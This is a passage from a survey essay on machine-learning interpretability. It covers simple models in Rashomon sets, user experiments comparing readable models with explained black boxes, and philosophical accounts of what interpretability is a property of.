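In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that large Rashomon sets often contain simple models. Their central argument treats models as points, with the distance between two models measuring how much their predictions differ. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, and every model in the family has a simple model within distance δ, then the simple model nearest the ball's centre lies inside the ball, so it is accurate enough to belong to the set.

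Both conditions matter because a Rashomon set can be large but too thin to contain such a ball, and the simple models may all be far from the accurate ones. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking whether several different learning methods reach similar accuracy on the data. If they do, a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed, though it may still be slow, since finding the best small tree or rule list is generally NP-hard. The argument supports Rudin's advice to try interpretable models first, at least for data with meaningful features. It is not a reason to expect an accurate simple model for language, where nobody has found a short rule list that competes with a large network.

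Equally accurate models can work differently, so even a perfect explanation of one may describe an accident of its training. The Guide Labs team respond by fixing the list of concepts and the meaning of "missing" before training starts. Explanations of models from separate training runs would then share a vocabulary, though they could still give different reasons for the same prediction.

### More than two options

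Andreas Madsen, one of Steerling-8B's developers, had earlier argued with Lakkaraju and colleagues in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that the choice between intrinsic and post-hoc methods is too narrow. They see few successes on either side. Post-hoc methods look promising until someone shows that they are unfaithful. Intrinsic methods often make only part of a model readable. For example, older language networks computed a weighted sum over the words of a text, and people read each weight as the importance of that word. But earlier layers had mixed information from different words, so a large weight on one word could reflect information from another.

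One option is to train a model so that a given explanation method becomes faithful to it, as Plumb and colleagues did. The method may be identical to a post-hoc one and run at the same stage, but the model has been changed to suit it. This can go wrong if the explanations come from a second network trained together with the first. The second network can learn to encode the prediction in its choice of "important" features, which makes it part of the black box.

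The second option is to train the model so that faithfulness is easy to measure. We can test whether a word matters by removing it and seeing whether the prediction changes, but ordinary models may behave oddly on incomplete texts. Including texts with missing words in training makes the test fair, and a computer can then search for the explanation that scores best on it. Madsen and colleagues point out that this works with general-purpose language models and needs no special architecture. Steerling-8B's mask uses the same idea.

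The third is to have the model explain itself in words, as chatbots already do. They are much more doubtful about this one. A model learns to write explanations from examples supplied by people who can't see how it reaches its answers. Training therefore rewards an explanation for sounding right to those people, whether or not it is true of the model.

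## Do people understand “interpretable” models better than explained black boxes?

Experiments have not found that people generally understand "interpretable" models better. People can predict the output of a very small readable model better than that of a hidden one, but this advantage disappears when the model has a few more features, and seeing a model's internals can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. Post-hoc explanations haven't done much better. In two studies with professional fraud analysts, the explanations raised the analysts' confidence without improving their decisions.

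### The same predictions with visible or hidden internals

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices online with the help of a linear regression. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some people saw a model with two features (bathrooms and square footage) and others saw one with eight. Half of each group also saw the model's coefficients. A separate group had no model.

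After ten practice apartments, everyone saw twelve more. For each one, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

The two groups with the two-feature model worked with the same function, so any difference in their behaviour must come from the presentation. The comparison between two and eight features is slightly less controlled because the functions differ. To keep them close, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage, and chose test apartments for which the models' rounded predictions matched, with one exception.

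| What people saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between their estimate and the model's | Average error in their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
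| No model | | | $331,000 |

Seeing the coefficients helped people predict the output of the two-feature model but not the eight-feature one. The two-feature model is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since anyone can multiply each feature by its coefficient and add the results. But the average guess was off by $132,000, or about 11% of the average price, which means many people can't have done the arithmetic.

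Having a model made people's estimates more accurate, but they followed the readable two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. Both models were more accurate than people were, so people would have done better to follow either one more closely.

The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not, the opposite of what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they encountered the model, and the difference disappeared.

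Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself, and people who guessed the model's inflated prediction well may have anchored on that number. Their fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and warned half the participants when an apartment was unusual. Without the warning, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million with visible coefficients and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the warning, it was $1.27 million in both groups. The disadvantage of the readable model therefore depended on what else the screen showed, and a short warning removed it.

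These experiments tested only laypeople using linear regression models of house prices. Participants also saw no post-hoc explanation of the hidden models, so the experiments compare readable models with unexplained black boxes.

### Trees and formulas against an explained forest

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues included explained black boxes in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, and the housing models predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant worked with one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The table shows how many responses Bell and colleagues analysed for each model.

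| Model | What people saw in addition to overall feature importance | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The tree diagram | 83 | 76 |
| Linear regression | The formula and its cutoff | 77 | 84 |
| Random forest | Nothing | 69 | 72 |
| Random forest with SHAP | SHAP values for the case | 91 | 88 |

Every participant saw how important each feature was to the model overall, so even the forest without SHAP came with a post-hoc explanation.

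For each model, people predicted the output for one student or house and named the feature that most affected the model's predictions overall. There was no significant difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes on either task in either field (p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.30). People in both fields rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

Comparing only the two categories hides large differences between individual models. In housing, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than the output of the linear regression or the forest without SHAP. With SHAP, they predicted the forest about as well as the tree. But the tree was the hardest model when people had to name the most important feature, with the lowest scores in both fields. In housing, 74 of the 76 people who saw the tree split their answers among three features, while 71 of the 84 who saw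 the linear formula chose the same one.

Bell and colleagues found that readers of the tree often chose the feature at its root, or one at the end of a branch, even though the list of feature importances indicated otherwise. The root is a poor guide to importance because a tree for the two-condition function can start with either input.

This study is weaker evidence than the apartment experiments. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the models are equally easy to understand, especially when each person gave only one answer per task and model. The models also compute different functions, so one may have been easier to predict for reasons unrelated to its form. Bell and colleagues admit that the second task confused some people, because it showed a single case but asked about the whole model. Participants spent about nine or ten minutes on the survey, and their answers had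 no consequences for a real student or house.

### Do more correct explanations help?

If people struggle with explained black boxes, it may be because the explanations are wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people irregular curves and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. Each curve contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly determined the AI's decision.

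In the fully correct condition, the heatmap covered the added peak or valley. In the other conditions, Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

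| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted significantly worse with 70% correctness than with 85% or 100%. Lowering correctness to 55% made little difference because their predictions were already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so improvements of about that size, which developers of explanation methods may be competing over, may not help people predict better.

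Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. With them, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many of the others scored close to chance. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the right pattern. The heatmaps showed where to look, but people still had to work out the rule themselves.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% condition, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group barely beat chance. When people say in a survey that an explanation helped them, their answers are therefore weak evidence that it did.

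Baer and colleagues deliberately used an artificial task with a simulated AI, so no trained model or actual explanation method was involved. They also had no group without explanations, which leaves open whether the worst heatmaps were useless or misleading.

### Tests with professionals

Studies in which laypeople guess at unfamiliar curves may not show how professionals use explanations at work. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), criticise earlier studies for this reason, including the apartment experiments and Bell and colleagues' survey. They worked with an online retailer that used a random forest to flag possible fraud, and with three professional analysts who reviewed the doubtful cases.

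The analysts reviewed 500 past transactions in each of seven conditions. They saw the transaction data alone, the data with the forest's risk score, or the data and score with an explanation from TreeSHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. In the other two conditions, a fake explanation listed either random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

The score alone cut the average review from 79 seconds to 51. Adding TreeSHAP raised it to 67 seconds, and adding TreeInterpreter raised it to 66. None of the explanations significantly reduced the share of revenue lost to wrong decisions, which was 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the three real methods. The random and irrelevant explanations led to similar losses. The analysts still felt more confident in their decisions when they had a real explanation.

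An earlier study with the same three analysts and the same methods concluded that explanations improved accuracy. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the newer study, and it counted every error equally, whatever the transaction was worth. Three analysts is a very small sample, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order. Practice can't explain the slowdown, because the explanations came after the score-only condition and practice should have made the analysts faster.

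*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also found higher confidence without better accuracy. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, and compared eight versions of Shapley values with no explanation, using logistic regression and boosted trees. No version reliably improved accuracy. The observational value function raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while the interventional one raised them by 11%, which could easily be chance. People tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

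Evidence from other fields is thinner and mostly concerns what people prefer. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh compared explanations of risk in pregnancy. They preferred readable rules combined with SHAP in 30 of 42 responses, and a black box with SHAP in ten. On the most complex of the three cases, the split was only eight to six. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law, found SHAP plots confusing. One thought that customers could contest a decision even if they did not understand the explanation.

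Experience may also change how people use a readable tool. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) analysed screen recordings of 12 clinicians. The nine senior clinicians tended to check the tool's reasoning against the patient's data, while the three junior ones relied more on its summary. With so few junior clinicians, this difference is best treated as a hypothesis.

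### Quick reading and careful auditing

Defenders of inherently interpretable models can reasonably object that the tasks in these experiments measure quick reading. A developer debugging a model, or an auditor checking whether it uses race, has days instead of minutes and asks about the model rather than a single case.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that these are good reasons to want a readable model, and their own work provides an example. The coefficients seem to have distracted the participants, but the researchers could see from them that the models would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used this to construct some of the unusual apartments.

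An auditor also benefits from exact answers. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) ran post-hoc methods on a readable model whose feature importances could be calculated exactly. With 500 samples, KernelSHAP's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the exact one. The correlation for LIME's ranking stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, and LIME got roughly half of the ten most important features wrong. But exactness helps only people who read the model correctly. Many of Bell and colleagues' participants drew the wrong conclusion from an exact picture of the tree, though training might prevent that mistake.

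The reply also narrows the claim, because if a readable model mainly benefits auditors and developers, a bank can't assume that its loan officers or applicants will understand the model just because it is a short formula. None of these experiments tested the auditors' advantage by hiding the same flaw in a readable model and an explained black box and comparing how many people found it in each.

Some auditing may not require readable internals. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model examined 32 clinical models, 24 of them with planted flaws, by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. It took a median of 16 minutes per model to write a simpler surrogate. By one standard measure of fit, its surrogates were more faithful than an analyst's for 28 of the 32 models. They were least faithful for neural networks.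 A surrogate that closely matches a model overall can still miss a flaw that affects only a few patients, so faithfulness doesn't guarantee a successful audit.

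## What have philosophers said interpretability is a property of?

Philosophers have variously assigned interpretability to the model, to explanations of the model, and to the relation between a model and the person who wants to understand it. At least one would rather do without the concept. Three cases help to compare their accounts:

- A bank shows the two-split tree from the loan example to an applicant who has never seen a decision tree.
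- A bank uses a forest of 500 trees whose majority vote makes the same decisions. It gives a rejected applicant at (1,0) the SHAP values for that decision, 0.05 for her income and −0.45 for her credit record.
- Researchers at OpenAI have partly verified a circuit with which a small language model seems to count open brackets, but they can't explain most of the network.

### Do networks contain their own explanations?

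The most direct claim that interpretability is a property of the model comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that generalises already contains explanations of its behaviour, which they call "ur-explanations" and which researchers can extract. An ur-explanation describes the steps by which the network computes its output, in terms of the representations it learned in training.

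Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the values inside the network, layer by layer. This formal definition seems too weak, because the transcoder that matched a small network's values perfectly by learning a lookup table would satisfy it. Elsewhere they also require the causal structure to match at each stage, which would rule the transcoder out.

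Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is something to extract by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. So the best theories are probably close to the truth, and the things they describe, such as electrons, probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning to networks and to explanations of them. Networks also predict new data well, so their representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. And if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the values at each layer, even when someone intervenes on them, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

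The first step shows at most that a network has picked up some structure. People may still be unable to grasp that structure, and more than one description of it may be correct, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that ur-explanations are unique. Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms that each fitted the same tiny network perfectly, which is evidence against uniqueness, at least for explanations more abstract than the network's raw arithmetic.

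Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims, and that a network might rely on "alien concepts" that no human could understand. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is that people can understand everything important in the behaviour of such systems or, in a weaker version, most of it. They present this as a conjecture and offer no argument for it. So a network may contain an explanation and still not be interpretable.

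The bracket circuit is the best example in support of this account. The network counts brackets in a particular way, which the circuit describes correctly or incorrectly, and the unexplored parts of the network have mechanisms too. SHAP values can't be explanatorily faithful to the forest, since a network that made the same decisions would get the same values. The account was made for networks, but if we extend it to trees, the applicant who misreads the tree is wrong about an explanation that is in front of her. The bank can't use the account to determine which model its applicants will understand.

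### Can a model be too complex to explain?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. They examine four established accounts of scientific explanation. According to the oldest, an explanation is a sound deduction from at least one law and some observations. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract iron and someone has put a magnet nearby. Adding the friction, the distance and more detailed laws of magnetism would make the explanation harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction and therefore an explanation.

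Erasmus and colleagues say the same of networks. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that hospital radiologists used to classify breast tissue by density. We can explain one classification by listing the pixel values, all the weights and connections, and the rule that the most probable class wins, since the output follows from these. On the other three accounts, an explanation gives statistical laws that make the outcome probable, the causal processes behind it, or the parts of a mechanism and what they do. Erasmus and colleagues argue that more detail doesn't stop any of these from being an explanation either.

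Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity damages understanding, which depends partly on the person. Their remedy is interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into a more understandable one. An interpretation can be local or global, and it can approximate the first explanation or be exactly equivalent to it. By this definition, LIME gives a local and approximate interpretation, while rewriting the four-term RBF sum as a two-split tree gives a global and exact one, at least on the four yes/no inputs. They add that someone who understands one of two equivalent forms may not understand the other, just as someone can understand an English sentence but not its translation.

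On this account, the tree, the forest and the network are all explainable from the start. The forest's explanation is up to 5,000 tests and a count of the votes. The SHAP values count as an interpretation of that explanation if they make the decision easier for the applicant to understand. The bracket circuit is an interpretation of a small part of the network. Even the tree may need an interpretation for a lay reader, such as "you need both a steady income and a clean record".

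An obvious objection is that this sets too low a standard for "explainable". A bank could send an applicant a million weights and truthfully say that it had explained her rejection. Erasmus and colleagues anticipate the objection that their thesis admits many bad explanations. They answer that accuracy is what makes something an explanation, and that people can be given a correct explanation before they understand it, as students often are.

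Whether that answer works depends on one's theory of explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts non-pragmatic theories, on which an explanation is the correct answer to a question, with pragmatic theories, on which it is a good answer to give to a particular audience. The million weights would fail as an explanation on a pragmatic theory, which is the kind the paper favours for AI.

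In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) call the distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to achieve explainability, which suggests it is not trivial. They also usually start with a model they want to understand, not an explanation they want to improve. The second point is especially clear for model-agnostic methods such as KernelSHAP, since someone who runs it on a secret model has no list of weights to interpret.

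Erasmus and colleagues are right that networks can be explained in principle. But if every model that a computer can run is explainable, a bank can't use explainability to choose between models. It is then more useful to ask which explanations people can understand, and on Erasmus and colleagues' own account, the answer depends on the user.

### Who needs to know what?

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be elements that the person could cite to explain what the system does. Opacity is then a person's lack of knowledge, so no system is opaque in itself.

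Zednik's main example is also a system for assessing loans. A teller needs to know what the system takes in and gives out, including the order in which to type a date of birth. An applicant wants to know why it rejected her, and a regulator wants to know why it rates people born abroad as risky, if it does. A developer who has to fix the system needs to know how it works inside. Zednik takes these what, why and how questions from David Marr's theory of explanation in cognitive science.

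He concludes that people asking why-questions often need to look at the environment instead of inside the machine. In a well-known story, which he considers probably apocryphal, a network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know about the weather and could not learn about it from a list of weights.

It would be a mistake to infer that applicants and officers have no use for a model's internals. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, avoids it by naming both what someone wants to explain and what does the explaining. Let F be the function, M the model that computes it, O the training procedure, D the data and ŷ a single output. Types of interpretability then include

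- M → ŷ, which explains one output by means of the model, as a saliency map does
- {D′, F} → F, which explains the function by trying it on new data D′, the only option for people without access to the model
- {M, O} → F, which explains the function by means of the model and its training.

An applicant may want an explanation of ŷ alone, but the best one may still draw on M or O.

Our own application of these types also clarifies an earlier result about Shapley values. Interventional values have the type {D, F} → ŷ, while path-dependent TreeSHAP has the type M → ŷ, so only the path-dependent values can differ between two trees that compute the same function. Whether an explanation depends on the representation therefore depends on the explanation's type.

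Räz accepts that interpretability has a psychological side and that some dependence on context is useful, but he denies that it is purely subjective. An explanation can be false even if an applicant finds it very clear.

### Understanding and the observer

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reaches a relational view from the opposite premise to Erasmus and colleagues. He holds that explanations must be true and that nobody can give a true explanation of a black box's individual decisions. He concludes that researchers should aim for understanding, which can rest on partly false models. (Fleisher similarly defends LIME as an idealisation.) A subway map distorts distances and tunnels, but it helps passengers as long as it has the right lines, stations and connections. Likewise, how accurate a model of a black box has to be depends on who will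 use it and for what.

Páez's premise is doubtful. One of his reasons is that many networks involve randomness, but most of it occurs in training, and a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. His other reason is that people could examine every weight and still not understand a decision. Erasmus and colleagues agree with that, and differ from Páez mainly over whether a list of the weights should be called an explanation. They apply the word even to things that don't help anyone understand, while Páez thinks it loses its meaning if it covers everything that does help.

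Páez also argues that understanding a decision requires some understanding of the model. Someone who knows that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is warming, but doesn't understand why if they can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. For the same reason, he thinks model-agnostic methods provide only "functional" understanding. People who change inputs and watch outputs can generalise from what they see, but only on weak evidence.

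This is too strict for the loan example. Four runs of the forest give its decision for every possible applicant, so anyone who has seen them can answer every what-if question about its decisions. But if income can take any value, a finite number of runs can't cover every applicant. In that case, the theorems by Günther and colleagues support Páez, because they show that local explanations reveal little about a function without some limit on how erratic it can be.

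Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, apply similar reasoning to models that people call interpretable by design. To call a model comprehensible, they argue, is to assume an observer who comprehends it. They use a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context).

In words, a person or an algorithm reasons about what is visible in the model, given background knowledge and a situation. Sokol and Vogt cite Bell and colleagues' finding that readers of a transparent decision tree often wrongly took the feature at its root to be the most important.

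The reasoning can also make up for a model's size. Even when a decision tree is too large to read, an algorithm can compare two neighbouring leaves and report a change that would reverse a decision. A separate procedure produces this explanation after training, but the explanation is exactly true of the tree. Sokol and Vogt therefore think the line between post-hoc methods and interpretability by design is blurred, and that it matters more whether the information comes from the model itself or from a surrogate.

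Their subtitle describes transparency as "necessary but insufficient" for comprehensibility. Bell and colleagues' results support the claim that it is insufficient. The claim that it is necessary is harder to defend if it means that people must be able to see inside the model, because they can learn the loan rule from four runs of a hidden forest. The claim is more plausible for someone who wants to know how the forest reaches its decisions.

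### Explainable or already explained?

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and a purpose. On their account, a model is explainable if there is an accurate explanation that the audience can understand and that serves the purpose. It is explained only once someone has produced and verified such an explanation.

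They also propose a test in which the developer divides the model into parts and annotates each part with a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for it. Further annotations explain how the parts combine. For a linear regression with five features, this takes one annotation per coefficient and another stating that the contributions add up. With 10,000 features, each coefficient is just as easy to annotate, but knowing that 10,000 contributions add up gives most people no useful picture of the model unless the features fall into meaningful groups.

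Merry and colleagues carried out the whole exercise for PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They wrote 12 annotations for its predictors, four for groups of predictors and one for the whole model. They intended these for researchers with experience of predictive models, so the exercise doesn't show that PREDICT is explainable to patients.

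Their argument that dense networks fail the test is less convincing. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, which form 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) possible subsets, any of which might be a meaningful part. But a linear regression with 336 features has just as many subsets of connections, and nobody has to search through them. The better reason, which they also give, is that every unit in a dense network connects to every unit in the next layer, so the structure doesn't show where to divide it. The test is also meant only as a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it may be explainable in some other way.

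The table applies four of the relational accounts to the three cases. The verdicts are our own.

| Account | Tree shown to a lay applicant | Forest with SHAP values | Network with a partly verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zednik | Opaque to her until she can read it | Answers part of her why-question | Answers one of a developer's how-questions |
| Páez | She understands it if she can answer what-if questions | Functional understanding only | Some understanding of one behaviour |
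| Sokol and Vogt | Transparent, but she may reason about it wrongly | Possibly truthful, but she has to interpret the numbers | Experts have to do the reasoning |
| Merry and colleagues | Explainable to her if some accurate account meets her needs | Evidence, but not yet an explanation | Partly explained |

The accounts differ most over the forest. Merry and colleagues don't count feature attributions as explanations, because a list of numbers contains no hypothesis about how the model behaves. That seems right for this applicant. From the value of −0.45, she can learn that her credit record counted against her, but not that a clean record would have been enough for approval. The bank could tell her that, and one run of the forest would verify it.

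For the network, the share of parts that people have annotated could measure how much they have explained. As a rough example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse code model have a reliable short rule. Merry and colleagues advise caution with such percentages because it is hard to know in advance which parts are most important to explain.

### Should we drop the concept?

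If interpretability depends so much on people's purposes, perhaps we should discuss those purposes instead. Krishnan defends a view of this kind in *Against Interpretability* (2020). According to Beisbart and Räz, she argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justifying the use of a model, dealing with discrimination, and combining human judgement with a model's output. On this view, we should pursue these goals directly, since we can describe them without mentioning interpretability. Erasmus and colleagues report that she also worries that defining interpretability leads people to look for solutions only in more transparent networks.

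In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar approach to medicine, arguing that a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it could prevent the model from working reliably on new patients or prevent doctors from making good decisions with it.

The study of fraud analysts supports this approach, since TreeSHAP values slowed the analysts down without significantly reducing losses. A retailer that wants to stop fraud can measure losses directly. Similarly, the applicant who can't read the tree probably wants a loan more than she wants to understand a model, so advice on repairing her credit record would help her more than a lesson on decision trees.

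Beisbart and Räz consider Krishnan's conclusion "too quick", since understanding may be valuable in itself and interpretability, like money, may be useful for many goals at once. The comparison with money is most persuasive when people don't know in advance what could go wrong. For example, the newsgroup classifier had met the obvious goal of high accuracy before LIME revealed its flaw. Researchers who study the bracket circuit also can't list every fault that a better understanding of language models might uncover. Krishnan's advice suits a bank with a definite task and a way to measure success better.

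### Interpretability as a disposition

Interpretability could also be a disposition, like solubility. Salt is soluble even in a dry jar because of its chemical structure, but it dissolves only when someone adds a suitable liquid. Similarly, a model's structure might make it interpretable even though people come to understand it only with a suitable procedure. Beisbart and Räz mention a related idea from earlier work by Beisbart, which treats opacity as a "disposition to resist epistemic access". Extending this idea to interpretability is our own proposal.

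The disposition would be grounded in the model. A person with a question and a procedure would trigger it, and the result would be understanding, which we could measure by how well the person predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. The tree could still be interpretable if an applicant misread it, because a sentence of instruction might be enough to correct her. We can't judge the disposition from one procedure. The forest's SHAP values leave the applicant unsure what would have reversed her rejection, but Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm would turn the same forest into a tree with two splits.

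An explainable model would differ from an explained one as a soluble substance differs from a dissolved one. The bracket circuit shows that people can understand one of the network's behaviours, but it is weak evidence about the rest, especially since the researchers chose to interpret circuits that looked simple.

This proposal faces the same objection as the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues. With unlimited time and help, people might understand almost any model, so almost any model would count as interpretable. Chemists avoid this problem with solubility by measuring how much of a substance dissolves in a given amount of liquid at a given temperature. A measure of interpretability would have to specify the audience, the time, the questions and the required accuracy. Researchers have no agreed standard for these, and the choice affects the results. In the apartment experiments, for example,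 seeing the coefficients helped people predict the output of a model with two features but not one with eight.

A procedure such as guided backpropagation can also produce a feeling of understanding that does not depend on what the model has learned. The disposition to produce understanding should therefore count as interpretability only when that understanding is correct and depends on the model. This is a reason to test people's predictions instead of asking whether they feel they understand.

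It is also unclear whether interpretability is grounded in the function a model computes or in how the model represents that function. The kernel machine, the network and the tree in the loan example make the same decisions, and a procedure that tries all four inputs can turn each of them into the same two-split tree. Given that procedure, the three are about equally interpretable as far as their decisions go. But rewriting a large network could produce a tree with far too many branches to handle. The representation then matters a great deal, because it determines how much work the procedure has to do.

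That amount of work also depends on the question, so neither trees nor linear models are easier to explain overall. Similarly, a substance that dissolves well in water may hardly dissolve in oil, so chemists specify the liquid when they describe solubility. Anyone claiming that a model is interpretable would likewise have to specify the question, the procedure and the person.
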